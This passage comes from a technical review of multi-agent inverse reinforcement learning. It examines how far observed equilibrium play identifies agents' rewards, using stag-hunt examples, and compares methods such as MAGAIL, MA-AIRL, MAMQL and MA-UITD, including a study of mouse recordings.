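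The algorithm can find, in polynomial time, parameters θ that make π† an ε-equilibrium, provided that the game meets some smoothness conditions and the gains from deviating are convex in θ. The gains are convex when rewards are linear in θ. The number of steps grows in proportion to 1/ε² in one-shot games and 1/ε¹⁰ in Markov games, so halving ε in a Markov game could take about a thousand times as many steps.

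These parameters need not be the true ones. In 500 simulated markets where buyers had linear utilities, the algorithm always recovered the buyers' budgets when these were the only unknowns. When it also had to infer how the buyers valued the goods, it recovered the true parameters in only 12% of markets, although the average total gain from deviating was still 0.012.

For the Spanish electricity market, the researchers had data on prices and total demand but not on policies. In their model, resellers set prices for today's and tomorrow's electricity, and consumers decide how much to buy. Without observed policies, the researchers searched for policies as well as parameters, and added a term to the objective for the difference between simulated and observed data. This version has a weaker guarantee because the search now includes the hard problem of finding an equilibrium. The algorithm reaches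 a point where small changes bring no improvement, but that point may not be the best solution.

The model's mean squared error in predicting prices was half that of ARIMA. However, the researchers say they tested the models on data from 2018 to 2020 and trained the final versions on data up to the end of 2018. If so, a third of the test period was also in the training data for both models.

### Experts who play imperfectly

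Under exact equilibrium conditions, even a rare mistake implies that the player is indifferent, as with the driver who stopped once in a million meetings. Wang and Klabjan (2018) allow for such mistakes with an algorithm that, as Lin and colleagues describe it, looks for rewards that minimize the margin between the experts' performance and the results of a Nash equilibrium. An occasional mistake then widens the margin slightly but doesn't rule out the true rewards.

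One drawback of this flexibility is that, to measure the margin, the algorithm has to compute what equilibrium play would achieve under the candidate rewards, which the two previous methods avoid. Zero rewards would also make the margin zero, so the observer has to exclude them with another assumption. And if the experts all make the same mistake consistently, searching for a small margin favors rewards under which it isn't a mistake.

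### Rewards from recordings of mice

Biologists can film animals interacting, but they rarely have a simulator that reproduces the animals' behavior. *MA-UITD*, from October 2026, presents a method that needs only the recordings. It restricts rewards to depend on the state that the agents arrive in:

rᵢ(s′) = wᵢ · Φ(s′).

A neural network produces the features Φ, which all agents share, while each agent has its own weights wᵢ. For each agent, a second network estimates Ψᵢ(s, aᵢ), the expected discounted sum of features after the agent takes action aᵢ in state s. This estimate averages over the other agents' actions because agent i chooses without seeing them. The value of the action is wᵢ · Ψᵢ(s, aᵢ), and the method assumes that each agent plays a logit response to these values.

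Training alternates between two steps:

- The program adjusts Ψᵢ and wᵢ so that recorded actions score higher than the alternatives. If actions are continuous, it uses actions from other moments in the recording as alternatives.
- It adjusts Φ and Ψᵢ to make them consistent over time, so that Ψᵢ at one step is close to the features of the next state plus γ times Ψᵢ at the next step.

The method also assumes that agents' expectations about one another match the recorded behavior. If they do, and everyone responds by the logit formula, the agents are in a logit QRE.

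The researchers first used three simulated games with known rewards. The table shows how closely the inferred rewards correlated with the true ones when agents had a fixed list of actions. It compares the results with those of MA-AIRL, an adversarial method that Yu, Song and Ermon introduced in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019).

| Agent's task | MA-UITD | MA-AIRL |
|---|---|---|
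| Covering two landmarks with a partner | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| Reaching a landmark despite an adversary | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Keeping the other agent from the landmark | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| Collecting gems alone or together | 0.71 | 0.23 |

With continuous actions, MA-UITD's correlations ranged from 0.34 for the adversary to 0.83 for the cooperative task.

The researchers then studied five pairs of mice that had to go to the same zone to get a reward. In each pair, one mouse had become the leader and the other the follower. Because a mouse might value almost anything, the researchers let the inferred rewards depend only on the two mice's positions and the distance between them. The leaders' inferred rewards depended mainly on their own positions. The followers' rose sharply when they were close to their partners, significantly more than the leaders' did (P = 0.026).

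The inferred rewards might not match what the mice want. A follower that cares only about food could also stay close to a leader that is better at finding the right zone. The researchers therefore claim only that the rewards are compatible with the recordings, meaning that the recorded actions are more likely than the alternatives, given what each agent expects the others to do. The estimates for places the mice rarely visited depend largely on the design of the neural networks.

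## How far does observed play determine the rewards?

The researchers who studied the mice claimed only that their inferred rewards were compatible with the recordings. Freihaut and Ramponi ask how much more an observer could conclude with unlimited data. An observer can learn little about rewards from Nash equilibrium play. Imperfect play provides more information, but usually not enough to predict how an agent would respond to a different opponent.

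### One equilibrium of the stag hunt

In the *stag hunt*, two players each decide whether to hunt a stag or a hare, and it takes both of them to catch a stag. Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, use these payoffs:

| | Player 2: stag | Player 2: hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: stag** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Player 1: hare** | 2, 0 | 1.5, 1.5 |

The game has three Nash equilibria: both hunt stag, both hunt hare, or each hunts stag 60% of the time.

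Suppose an observer sees both players always hunt stag. Each player must then like stag at least as much as hare when the other hunts stag. That is the only condition, and it leaves out both of the payoffs that a player gets when the other hunts hare. Freihaut and Ramponi give two examples of games that fit the record. In one, both players get 2 if they both hunt stag, −1 if they both hunt hare and 0 otherwise. Stag is then the better choice whatever the other player does, so the equilibrium in which both hunt hare has disappeared. In the other, the payoffs are again the same for both players:

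| A player's own choice | Payoff if the partner hunts stag | Payoff if the partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 2 | −1 |
| Hare | 2 | −10 |

Suppose the rewards inferred for a stag hunt give a player 2 for either choice when the partner hunts stag, and more for stag than for hare when the partner hunts hare. Both hunting stag is still an equilibrium, but so are the two outcomes in which exactly one player hunts hare. Those two outcomes are not equilibria of the true game, where a player who hunts stag alone gets 0 and could get 1.5 by switching to hare.

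These false equilibria require players to be indifferent between stag and hare when the other hunts stag. If they strictly preferred stag, the one hunting hare would switch. With three or more actions per player, no such tie is necessary. Observed play does not constrain the payoffs for outcomes in which both players depart from their observed actions, so the recovered payoffs can make any of these outcomes a strict equilibrium.

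### What a false equilibrium can cost

Freihaut and Ramponi prove that an equilibrium of the recovered game can have a Nash gap of order 1/(1 − γ) in the true game. When rewards are bounded, values are at most of this order, so the error is about as large as it could be. In their example, two agents each choose action 1 or 2, and their joint choice determines which state they stay in forever. The table lists agent 1's first reward, then agent 2's, then the reward that both agents get at every later step.

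| Agent 1, agent 2 | True first rewards | True later reward | Recovered first rewards | Recovered later reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 3, 2 | 1 | 2, 2 | 1 |
| 1, 2 | 0, 0 | 0 | −1, 2 | 1 |
| 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 2, −1 | 1 |
| 2, 2 | 2, 3 | 1 | −2, −2 | −1 |

The observer sees both agents choose action 1. The recovered rewards are consistent with this, but they also make both mismatched pairs of actions equilibria. If agent 1 chooses action 1 and agent 2 chooses action 2, they earn nothing at every step of the true game. Either agent could earn 2 immediately and 1 at every later step by matching the other, so the Nash gap is 2 + γ/(1 − γ), which is 11 for γ = 0.9 and 101 for γ = 0.99.

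Freihaut and Ramponi state this result for every algorithm that returns a reward other than a constant, but their proof uses one particular recovered reward, which again contains ties. An algorithm could instead return a reward that makes action 1 strictly better whatever the other agent does. The observed equilibrium would then be the only one, and the gap would be zero. Freihaut and Ramponi suggest developing such algorithms. But such a reward rules out the true equilibrium in which both agents choose 2, so it couldn't explain their behavior if they switched to it.

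They also propose a stricter definition of the feasible set, which requires every Nash equilibrium of the true game to remain an equilibrium. In the stag hunt, let g be a player's gain from hunting stag rather than hare when the other hunts stag, and h the gain from hunting hare rather than stag when the other hunts hare. The two pure equilibria require g ≥ 0 and h ≥ 0, and the randomized one requires 0.6g = 0.4h. So either both are zero or h is 1.5 times g, as in the true game. Both false games above fail this test.

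An observer who has seen one equilibrium can't compute the others without knowing the payoffs. Even with known payoffs, finding a single Nash equilibrium is intractable in general.

### What mistakes add

In a logit QRE, agents choose every action some of the time, so an agent's behavior reflects its rewards against every action the opponent might take. Freihaut and Ramponi compared learning from Nash play with learning from QRE play in the game with four joint choices. They repeatedly found a reward that fitted the observed equilibrium, computed its equilibria and picked one at random to test in the true game. Rewards recovered from Nash play produced equilibria that the true game does not have, while those recovered from QRE play produced no new pure equilibria and correlated more closely with the true rewards.

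This result isn't guaranteed in other games, or even for every reward that fits. In the stag hunt with precision η = 2.93, there is a QRE in which each player hunts stag 90% of the time. An observer who knows η can infer that stag is better than hare by 0.75 on average, so

0.9g − 0.1h = 0.75.

The true values, g = 1 and h = 1.5, satisfy this equation, but so do g = −0.5 and h = −12. With the second pair, each player wants to do the opposite of the other, and the pure equilibria are the two outcomes in which exactly one player hunts stag.

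A limit on the size of payoffs can exclude such games. If payoffs lie between −3 and 3, then h is at least −6 and g must be at least 0.17, so each player prefers stag when the other hunts stag. Freihaut and Ramponi assume bounded rewards throughout, which may help explain why they found no new pure equilibria.

### When is the quantal response equilibrium unique?

Freihaut and Ramponi say that entropy regularization leaves only one equilibrium and so removes the problem of equilibrium selection. They cite a paper on competitive games by Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove. In general-sum games the claim can be false. If the other player hunts stag with probability x, hunting stag is better than hunting hare by 2.5x − 1.5. Both players hunt stag with the same probability in every logit QRE of this game, and it satisfies

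log [x / (1 − x)] = η (2.5x − 1.5).

With η = 1, the only solution is 35%. There are three solutions when η is above about 2.76. At η = 2.93, they are 1.3%, 75% and 90%. Leonardos and Piliouras show that learning players can move permanently from one solution to another. If either player explores enough for a while, which amounts to lowering that player's precision, the QRE in which both usually hunt stag disappears. Both players then switch to hare and keep hunting it after the exploration ends.

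Yu and colleagues' requirement on the cost matrices, which zero-sum games meet but the stag hunt doesn't, ensures a unique QRE. Low precision also ensures one. A logit probability changes by at most η/4 for each unit of change in the difference between two actions' payoffs. With two actions per player, let kᵢ be how much this difference changes for player i when the other player switches action. If η²k₁k₂ < 16, the players' responses to each other are too weak to support more than one QRE.

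In the stag hunt, k₁ and k₂ are both 2.5, so the condition holds for any precision η below 1.6. In the game with four joint choices, future rewards increase k₁ and k₂. Both are 23 when γ = 0.9, so the condition holds only if η is below 0.17. A unique QRE is therefore harder to ensure when agents care about the distant future.

Analysts sometimes choose among several QREs by starting from random play at η = 0 and following the equilibrium as precision rises. *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (2013) notes that, in games with two actions per player and two strict equilibria, this path leads to the *risk-dominant* equilibrium, the safer one when each player is unsure what the other will do. In the stag hunt, that equilibrium is for both to hunt hare, so the rule would give the wrong forecast for two players who have always hunted stag together.

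When a game has several quantal response equilibria (QREs), it is harder to use the recovered rewards to predict what the agents will do, but no harder to infer those rewards in the first place.

### Unknowns and equations

Let μ and ν be the policies of agents 1 and 2, and let r(s, a, b) be agent 1's reward when the agents choose a and b in state s. Rearranging the logit formula gives

Σ_b ν(b | s) r(s, a, b) = (1/η) log μ(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ_s′ P^ν(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

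where V is agent 1's value, including the entropy bonus, and P^ν gives the transition probabilities averaged over agent 2's actions. The left side is agent 1's *average reward* for action a against this opponent. The individual rewards r(s, a, b) appear nowhere else.

With ten states and five actions per agent, agent 1 has 250 unknown rewards. The 50 equations, one for each state and action of agent 1, add ten more unknowns, the values V(s). That leaves 210 quantities undetermined. Ten of these are the values. The other 200 come from averaging over the opponent's actions, because an analyst can add to r any amounts that average to zero under ν without changing the equations.

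In a one-shot game, V is a single constant, so observed play determines the average payoffs up to that constant. In a Markov game, one record doesn't determine even the average rewards without further information about V.

### Conditions that determine more

Observing the same agent against different opponents helps because each opponent weights the rewards differently. In the stag hunt, suppose a player hunts stag 32% of the time when a new partner does so half the time. With η = 2.93, stag must be worse than hare by 0.25 on average, so 0.5g − 0.5h = −0.25. Combined with the earlier equation, this gives g = 1 and h = 1.5. In general, if the opponent has m actions, the observer needs the player's responses to m linearly independent policies to determine how the player ranks its own actions against each opponent action. The player must also know each policy and respond to it.

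Known features reduce the number of unknowns, but Bergerault and colleagues point out that play against a fixed opponent can determine at most n − 1 feature weights for a player with n actions. Play against other opponents adds equations, and an observer who controls the opponent can choose informative policies for it. Different states of a Markov game can also add equations. Virk and colleagues combine the equations from all states of a zero-sum game, and the combined system must have full rank, though the equations from any single state need not.

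Without such features, the observer also has to determine V. Freihaut and Ramponi adapt a condition from single-agent research. Suppose agent 1 faces two opponents, with discount factors γ₁ and γ₂, and has the same average rewards against both. The right side of the equation for average rewards must then be equal in the two cases. With |S| states, this gives a linear system for the 2|S| values in V₁ and V₂, with a block of rows for each action a:

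[ I − γ₁P₁ₐ   I − γ₂P₂ₐ ],

where P₁ₐ and P₂ₐ are the transition matrices for action a against each opponent. The average rewards are determined up to a constant exactly when this matrix has rank 2|S| − 1. A higher rank is impossible, because adding c/(1 − γ₁) to V₁ and c/(1 − γ₂) to V₂ raises both sets of average rewards by c.

Equal average rewards are a strong assumption. In the stag hunt, the average payoff from hunting stag is three times the probability that the partner also hunts stag, so it changes whenever that probability changes. The assumption is more plausible when agents affect each other mainly through the state, for instance by getting in each other's way. It also holds if the opponent keeps its policy while the transition probabilities change, but an opponent that adapts to the new conditions will usually change its policy.

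Knowing the average rewards against one opponent still doesn't tell the observer how the agent would respond to another. That changes if rewards are *separable*, meaning that

r(s, a, b) = r_A(s, a) + r_B(s, b).

The difference in reward between two of agent 1's actions is then the same whatever agent 2 does, so the average rewards determine it for every opponent. But this assumption excludes much of the interaction that makes a game strategic. A crash at the crossing depends on both drivers' actions, and the stag hunt would be separable only if h equaled −g.

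Freihaut and Ramponi also state a rank condition for recovering both r_A and r_B when the two opponents have different policies, but no game can meet it. r_B enters the system only as the difference between its averages under the two policies. Changing that difference can offset a constant added to V₁ alone or to V₂ alone, so at least two quantities remain free, but the condition allows only one.

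### What is different from a single agent

Some of this ambiguity exists with a single agent too. Cao and colleagues showed that if the agent makes logit choices with known precision, any function V is consistent with its policy, and each V corresponds to exactly one reward function. Changing V by φ adds φ(s) − γφ(s′) to the reward for moving from s to s′. This is called *potential shaping*. Over a whole history, the additions cancel except for the first term:

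[φ(s₀) − γφ(s₁)] + γ[φ(s₁) − γφ(s₂)] + … = φ(s₀).

The agent can't influence φ(s₀), so its best policy doesn't change. The same cancellation works for every agent in a game, whatever the others do, so potential shaping preserves all equilibria.

In a game, rewards consistent with the observed play can also differ by amounts that average to zero over the opponent's actions. These amounts have no effect while the opponent's policy stays the same, but they can reverse an agent's best response when that policy changes, as in the stag hunt with g = −0.5 and h = −12. A reward inferred for a single agent can similarly give the wrong policy when the transition probabilities change, but in a game this can happen merely because another agent adapts.

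False equilibria are partly specific to games. A single agent's reward also has bad optimal policies if it ranks a bad action equal to the observed one. But if it strictly favors the observed action in every state, no other policy is optimal. In a game, other equilibria can exist even when every agent strictly prefers its observed action, given what the others did.

For example, suppose each agent chooses once between actions 1 and 2. An agent who chooses action 1 earns a reward of 1 at every step from then on, and an agent who chooses action 2 earns nothing, whatever the other does. A record of both agents choosing action 1 also fits a game in which they earn 1 per step only if their choices match. Both choosing action 2 is a strict equilibrium of this recovered game, but its Nash gap in the true game is 1/(1 − γ).

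### How much data it takes

Freihaut and Ramponi bound the number of samples needed to estimate the feasible set from QRE play. They assume a simulator that can draw a next state for any state and joint action, and that agents choose every action with probability at least Δ. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, it is enough to have

γ² R²_max |S||A||B| / [(1 − γ)⁴ ε² Δ⁴]

samples. With high probability, every reward in the true set then has a counterpart in the estimated set, and the reverse, for which the recovered policies have a gap of at most ε in the entropy-regularized game. The factors have different origins:

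- |S||A||B| is the number of combinations of a state and a joint action. The simulator has to sample each one, so the bound grows exponentially with the number of agents.
- R_max is the largest possible reward. Doubling all rewards doubles the errors, and removing a doubled error takes four times as much data. Halving ε also quadruples the bound.
- (1 − γ)⁴ appears because values can be as large as R_max/(1 − γ), and because errors in rewards add up over about 1/(1 − γ) steps. Both effects are squared.
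- Δ⁴ comes from dividing by the probabilities of rare actions. If the rarest action becomes half as common, the bound rises 16-fold.
- γ² reflects the fact that errors in the transition probabilities affect only future rewards.

The factor γ² should apply only to the part of the bound that concerns transitions. As written, the bound is zero when γ = 0, even though the observer would still have to estimate the policies. The bound also treats the temperature 1/η as a constant, but errors in the estimated policies matter more when the temperature is high.

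For pure Nash equilibria, Freihaut and Ramponi derive a similar bound without Δ, because seeing each agent act once in a state reveals its deterministic policy there. Pure Nash play therefore takes less data to analyze, but the resulting set of rewards is less informative.

A reward from this set can still be useful if the observer chooses it well. In another experiment, two agents had to reach their goals on a 3 × 3 grid. Freihaut and Ramponi estimated the feasible set from Nash play and picked a reward that favored the observed actions by as large a margin as possible, which avoids ties. They compared it with *behavior cloning*, which copies the observed actions. Behavior cloning did better on the original grid when there were few samples. When the researchers added an obstacle, one agent could not reach its goal with the copied policy, and agents trained on the recovered reward had a smaller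 Nash gap.

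## How do adversarially trained networks recover several agents' rewards?

A program with a separate condition for every state and action works for a small grid, but not for agents with continuous positions and speeds, so adversarial methods use neural networks instead. A *discriminator* takes a state and an action and estimates the probability D that they come from the recorded behavior rather than from a simulation. A *generator*, which here is an agent's policy, produces the simulated behavior and receives a higher reward when D is higher. They are trained alternately until, ideally, the discriminator can no longer distinguish simulated behavior from recorded behavior.

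Suppose a recorded driver goes in 90% of meetings, while the policy goes in half. If the discriminator is trained on equal numbers of examples from each, its best estimate of the probability D that an action came from the driver is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5) = 64% for going and 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5) = 17% for stopping. A common reward for the policy is log D − log(1 − D), which is 0.59 for going and −1.61 for stopping, so the policy learns to go more often. Ho and Ermon introduced this approach for a single agent in 2016 and called it generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL).

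### From Nash equilibrium to discriminators

Song, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, extended GAIL to several agents. Their method, MAGAIL, starts by writing Nash equilibrium as a minimization problem. Let vᵢ(s) be a candidate value of state s to agent i, and qᵢ(s, aᵢ) what the agent can expect from action aᵢ if the others follow their policies and later states are worth vᵢ. The problem is to choose policies and values that minimize

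Σᵢ Σₛ [vᵢ(s) − Σ πᵢ(aᵢ | s) qᵢ(s, aᵢ)], subject to vᵢ(s) ≥ qᵢ(s, aᵢ) for every i, s and aᵢ.

The constraints keep the sum from being negative, and it reaches zero exactly when the policies form a Nash equilibrium.

To compare candidate rewards, Song and colleagues need to know by how much a policy violates the constraints, so they move the constraints into the objective with Lagrange multipliers. They first replace the one-step constraints with equivalent ones for longer histories of states and agent i's own actions. They then set each multiplier to the probability of that history if agent i switches to another policy πᵢ while the others keep to π*. As the histories get longer, the Lagrangian approaches

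Σᵢ [uᵢ(πᵢ, π*₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(π*)],

where uᵢ is agent i's expected discounted reward. This is the total gain from deviating alone, which Goktas and colleagues also use. MAGAIL looks for rewards under which the recorded policies beat such deviations by as much as possible, minus a penalty on the rewards. One particular penalty turns the search into a contest between policies and discriminators, with one discriminator Dᵢ per agent. The discriminators maximize, and the policies minimize,

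Σᵢ { E_record[log Dᵢ(s, aᵢ)] + E_simulated[log(1 − Dᵢ(s, aᵢ))] }.

The derivation assumes that the recovered game has only one equilibrium, which is often false. It also compares each learned policy with the recorded one while the other agents follow their recorded behavior. The experts are no longer available, so the algorithm trains the learned policies against one another. Song and colleagues prove that the recorded policies are the best solution either way, but until training is complete, each policy trains against imperfect copies of the other experts.

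The method has three versions, depending on what the observer knows about the rewards:

- In the *centralized* version, all agents share one reward, and a single discriminator judges their joint action.
- In the *decentralized* version, the rewards can be related in any way, and each agent has its own discriminator.
- In the *zero-sum* version, the discriminator learns a reward for agent 1 that is high when the recorded agent 1 meets the learned agent 2, and low when the learned agent 1 meets the recorded agent 2. This works because, at a zero-sum equilibrium, agent 1 can't lose if agent 2 deviates and can't gain by deviating itself.

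The decentralized version can miss coordination between agents. If the data from the traffic light example omit the light's color, neither discriminator could distinguish the recorded drivers from two simulated drivers who each go at random half the time, even though the simulated drivers would often crash. In a longer game, the discriminators' input would also include later states that show the crashes.

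Song and colleagues tested MAGAIL on simulated agents moving in two dimensions. In one task, three agents had to cover three landmarks. The table shows the agents' average reward on this task. Experts earned −13.5 and random policies earned −128.

| Recorded episodes | Behavior cloning | GAIL, one agent at a time | Decentralized MAGAIL | Centralized MAGAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −56.8 | −55.0 | −50.0 | −46.7 |
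| 200 | −43.1 | −39.2 | −25.6 | −23.1 |
| 400 | −25.8 | −18.8 | −15.6 | −15.3 |

Decentralized MAGAIL needed half as many episodes as behavior cloning to reach a reward of about −26. In a competitive game where an adversary tries to keep an agent from its target, training the adversary with MAGAIL instead of behavior cloning lowered the agent's average reward by at most 1. But rewards varied by about 20 between episodes and the averages cover 100 episodes, so chance could explain the difference.

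In another test, two-legged robots had to carry a long plank over bumpy ground, but the demonstrations showed them carrying a heavier plank on flat ground. Cloned policies failed 39.8% of the time and centralized MAGAIL failed 26.2% of the time, though MAGAIL had the advantage of practicing on the bumpy ground.

### Why MAGAIL's discriminators don't provide rewards

Once the simulated driver also goes in 90% of meetings, the discriminator's best estimate is 50% for both actions. The reward log D − log(1 − D) is then zero for both, which is consistent with any behavior. So the better MAGAIL imitates, the less we can learn about the agents' objectives from its discriminators. Yu and colleagues observed this in 2019 in a task with three landmarks, where the correlation between MAGAIL's reward signal and the true reward was high early in training and then fell sharply.

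### An equilibrium with a unique solution

Yu and colleagues designed MA-AIRL to keep the reward information. They wanted to find the rewards that make the recorded behavior most likely, which requires a probability for every joint action under given rewards. Quantal response equilibrium (QRE) provides only equations that these probabilities must satisfy, and the equations can have several solutions.

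"Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" introduced the *logistic stochastic best response equilibrium* (LSBRE). Before anything happens, the agents take turns revising their planned actions. Each agent sees the others' current choices and chooses its own action with probability proportional to exp(η uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)). The LSBRE is the probability distribution over joint actions that this process approaches after many revisions. It is unique because every joint action always remains possible. Statisticians use a similar procedure, Gibbs sampling, to draw from complicated distributions.

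At the original crossing with η = 1, a driver goes with probability 73% if the other is stopping and practically never if the other is going. In the limit, only driver 1 goes in 42% of meetings, only driver 2 goes in 42%, and both stop in 16%. They almost never crash, unlike the drivers in Aguirre Salazar and colleagues' model, who revise their actions at the same time.

For a Markov game with a fixed number of steps, the calculation starts at the last step and works backward. The payoffs at each step include the value of the later steps, with an entropy bonus.

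### Pseudolikelihood

The LSBRE has no simple formula in most games, but each agent's response to the others' actions does. Yu and colleagues replace the joint probability of the recorded actions with the product of these responses, called the *pseudolikelihood*:

π(a | s) ≈ Πᵢ πᵢ(aᵢ | a₋ᵢ, s).

The joint probability that only driver 1 goes in a meeting at the crossing is 42%, while the product is 73% × 100%. The pseudolikelihood still leads to the right payoffs. Driver 1 goes in 73% of the meetings in which driver 2 stops, and log(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1 is the true gain from going. Yu and colleagues prove that, with enough data, maximizing the pseudolikelihood gives the same answer as maximizing the joint likelihood if the agents play an LSBRE.

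Real agents may not follow the LSBRE. Under the LSBRE, two drivers with the same payoffs each go first equally often, however large η is. A pair in which driver 1 always goes first would contradict this, but the pseudolikelihood wouldn't reveal the conflict, because it depends only on how each driver responds to the other. Driver 1 goes when driver 2 stops, and driver 2 stops when driver 1 goes, as drivers with equal payoffs would also do.

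### Building the reward into the discriminator

Computing these response probabilities over whole histories is too slow in large games, so MA-AIRL approximates them with adversarial training. The discriminator for agent i has the form

Dᵢ = exp(fᵢ(s, a)) / [exp(fᵢ(s, a)) + qᵢ(aᵢ | s)],

where qᵢ is the probability that the learned policy chooses aᵢ, and a neural network learns fᵢ. The policy's reward, log Dᵢ − log(1 − Dᵢ), then simplifies to fᵢ − log qᵢ. The second term gives the policy a bonus for randomizing.

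As in MAGAIL, D ends at 50%, but here this means fᵢ = log qᵢ, which differs between actions. For the driver who goes 90% of the time, f is −0.11 for going and −2.30 for stopping. The difference of 2.2 is the payoff difference that the logit formula implies with η = 1.

In a longer game, f measures how much better an action is than the agent's average, including its later consequences. To separate out the immediate reward, Yu and colleagues set

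fᵢ(s, a, s′) = gᵢ(s, a) + γhᵢ(s′) − hᵢ(s)

and report g as the reward. The other two terms have the form of potential shaping and are there to absorb the value of future states. But the formula doesn't force them to. If transitions are deterministic, g could absorb all the shaping and leave h at zero without changing f.

The published algorithm also gives g only the state and agent i's own action, although in the formulas g can depend on everyone's actions. This simplification matters when agent i faces new opponents. At a one-shot crossing, such a reward could represent how good going is on average against the recorded driver 2, but not that going is good when driver 2 stops and terrible when driver 2 goes.

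Yu and colleagues compared MA-AIRL with MAGAIL using 200 demonstrations of 50 steps each. In the landmark task, MA-AIRL earned −47.5 and MAGAIL −52.8, compared with −43.2 for the experts. In a communication task, where a speaker guides a listener to a landmark, both came within 0.1 of the experts' −12.7. The methods differed more in the rewards they learned, and the table shows how those rewards correlate with the true ones.

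| Task | MAGAIL | MA-AIRL |
|---|---|---|
| Covering three landmarks | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| Communication | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Reaching a target despite an adversary (average of both sides) | 0.45 | 0.69 |

These were strong results in 2019, but Gruver, Song and colleagues wrote in *Multi-agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Latent Variables* that the techniques of the time needed too much data, trained unstably or scaled poorly to many agents. They proposed learning one shared reward function for agents that behave alike.

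### Getting more from each demonstration

Exploiting symmetry can reduce the need for data. If a group of robots and their surroundings rotate by 90 degrees, the robots' best actions rotate too. *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tian, Qi and colleagues, 2025) adds rotated and reflected copies of the demonstrations, using eight transformations in all, and trains the discriminators on both the originals and the copies.

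With ten simulated agents, this improved both MAGAIL and MA-AIRL in gathering, pursuit and flocking tasks, whatever the number of demonstrations. Real wheeled robots using policies from the improved MA-AIRL travelled 13% less distance when gathering and 17% less when chasing a target. The evidence that the rewards themselves are more accurate is weaker. Tian and colleagues show a picture of the rewards in one state, and prove that using symmetry never worsens a worst-case error bound. The proof treats the joint policy as optimal for a single shared reward, so it doesn't cover agents with conflicting objectives. The task must also actually have the assumed symmetry, and traffic that keeps right doesn't have mirror symmetry because its mirror image shows drivers keeping left.

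### Learning without a discriminator

Haynam, Khoja and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations*, avoid the contest altogether. Their method, MAMQL, learns one function per agent, Q̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ), the value of an action averaged over what the others do. The logit formula turns it into a policy, and the agent's average reward follows by subtraction:

R̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) = Q̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) − γ E[Vᵢ(s′)],

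where Vᵢ, which includes an entropy bonus, also follows from Q̄ᵢ. Training maximizes

E_record[φ(R̄ᵢ)] − (1 − γ) E[Vᵢ(s₀)], with φ(x) = x − x²/4.

The first term favors high rewards for recorded actions, up to a limit of 2, where φ peaks. The second keeps the program from raising the value of everything. A separate network then searches for joint-action rewards with the right averages. Many sets of rewards have those averages, as the equations for average rewards in the previous section imply, so the result depends partly on an added penalty.

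The table shows average returns in three simulated games. In Gems, two agents collect gems alone or, for a larger reward, together. In Overcooked, two cooks make soup. In the intersection game, four cars must negotiate who goes first. "Joint IQ-Learn" is a simple multi-agent extension of the single-agent method that MAMQL builds on.

| Method | Gems (per agent) | Overcooked | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
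| Experts | 14.4 | 24.3 | 1.72 |
| MAMQL | 13.1 | 13.2 | 1.71 |
| Joint IQ-Learn | 11.5 | 8.5 | 0.31 |
| Behavior cloning | 4.5 | 0.01 | −0.14 |
| MA-AIRL | 2.0 | 0.01 | −1.62 |

MAMQL converged after 4,000 to 13,000 practice episodes, and joint IQ-Learn after 31,000 to 45,000. Haynam and colleagues list 100,000 for MA-AIRL in every game, but its poor returns suggest that this was a limit on training rather than the point of convergence. MAMQL also kept its lead with fewer demonstrations. The exact amount of data is unclear because the paper gives its dataset sizes in steps in one place and in episodes in another.

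### Good policies with poor rewards

Haynam and colleagues report that the squared error in MAMQL's rewards was 3 to 300 times smaller than in the baselines'. But they measured it on trajectories from training, and squared error can be misleading when most rewards are zero. In Gems, predicting zero at every step would give a small error without identifying which gems the agents are rewarded for.

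*MA-UITD*, the offline method from the mouse study, provides a separate comparison on new trajectories. The first four numeric columns show returns, and the last shows the correlation between MAMQL's rewards and the true rewards.

| Agent's task | Experts | MA-AIRL | MAMQL | MA-UITD | Correlation, MAMQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covering two landmarks with a partner | −21.6 | −22.1 | −28.1 | −21.8 | −0.14 |
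| Reaching a landmark despite an adversary | −7.23 | −7.89 | −7.44 | −7.32 | 0.00 |
| Keeping the other agent from the landmark | 0.72 | −0.04 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| Collecting gems alone or together | 3.58 | 0.52 | 2.59 | 2.95 | 0.14 |

A high return is weak evidence that the learned rewards are accurate. The agent trying to reach the landmark earned a higher return with MAMQL than with MA-AIRL, although MAMQL's rewards were unrelated to the true ones and MA-AIRL's had a correlation of 0.58 with them. This can happen because MAMQL's policy comes directly from Q̄ᵢ, so errors in the network that learns joint-action rewards never affect the policy.

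MA-AIRL scored low in Gems for a different reason: it learned only to compete, although half the demonstrations were cooperative and half were competitive. MA-UITD had the best returns and correlations of the three methods in all four roles, without any practice in the games. It assumes that rewards depend only on the state an agent reaches, which suits these tasks because most of the reward comes from being in the right place.

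### What a high correlation leaves open

Most of these papers judge rewards by *Pearson correlation*, which measures how closely the relationship between two sets of numbers fits a straight line, or by *Spearman correlation*, which compares only their rankings. Pearson correlation ignores scale and added constants, which is reasonable because neither affects best responses. But both measures give most weight to common situations and count parts of the reward that the agent can't influence.

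The stag hunt shows how misleading this can be. In the QRE with η = 2.93, both players hunt stag 90% of the time. The recovered payoffs in the last column fit player 1's behavior exactly:

| Player 1, player 2 | Share of rounds | True payoff | Recovered payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag, stag | 81% | 3 | 3 |
| Hare, stag | 9% | 2 | 2.5 |
| Stag, hare | 9% | 0 | 0 |
| Hare, hare | 1% | 1.5 | −3 |

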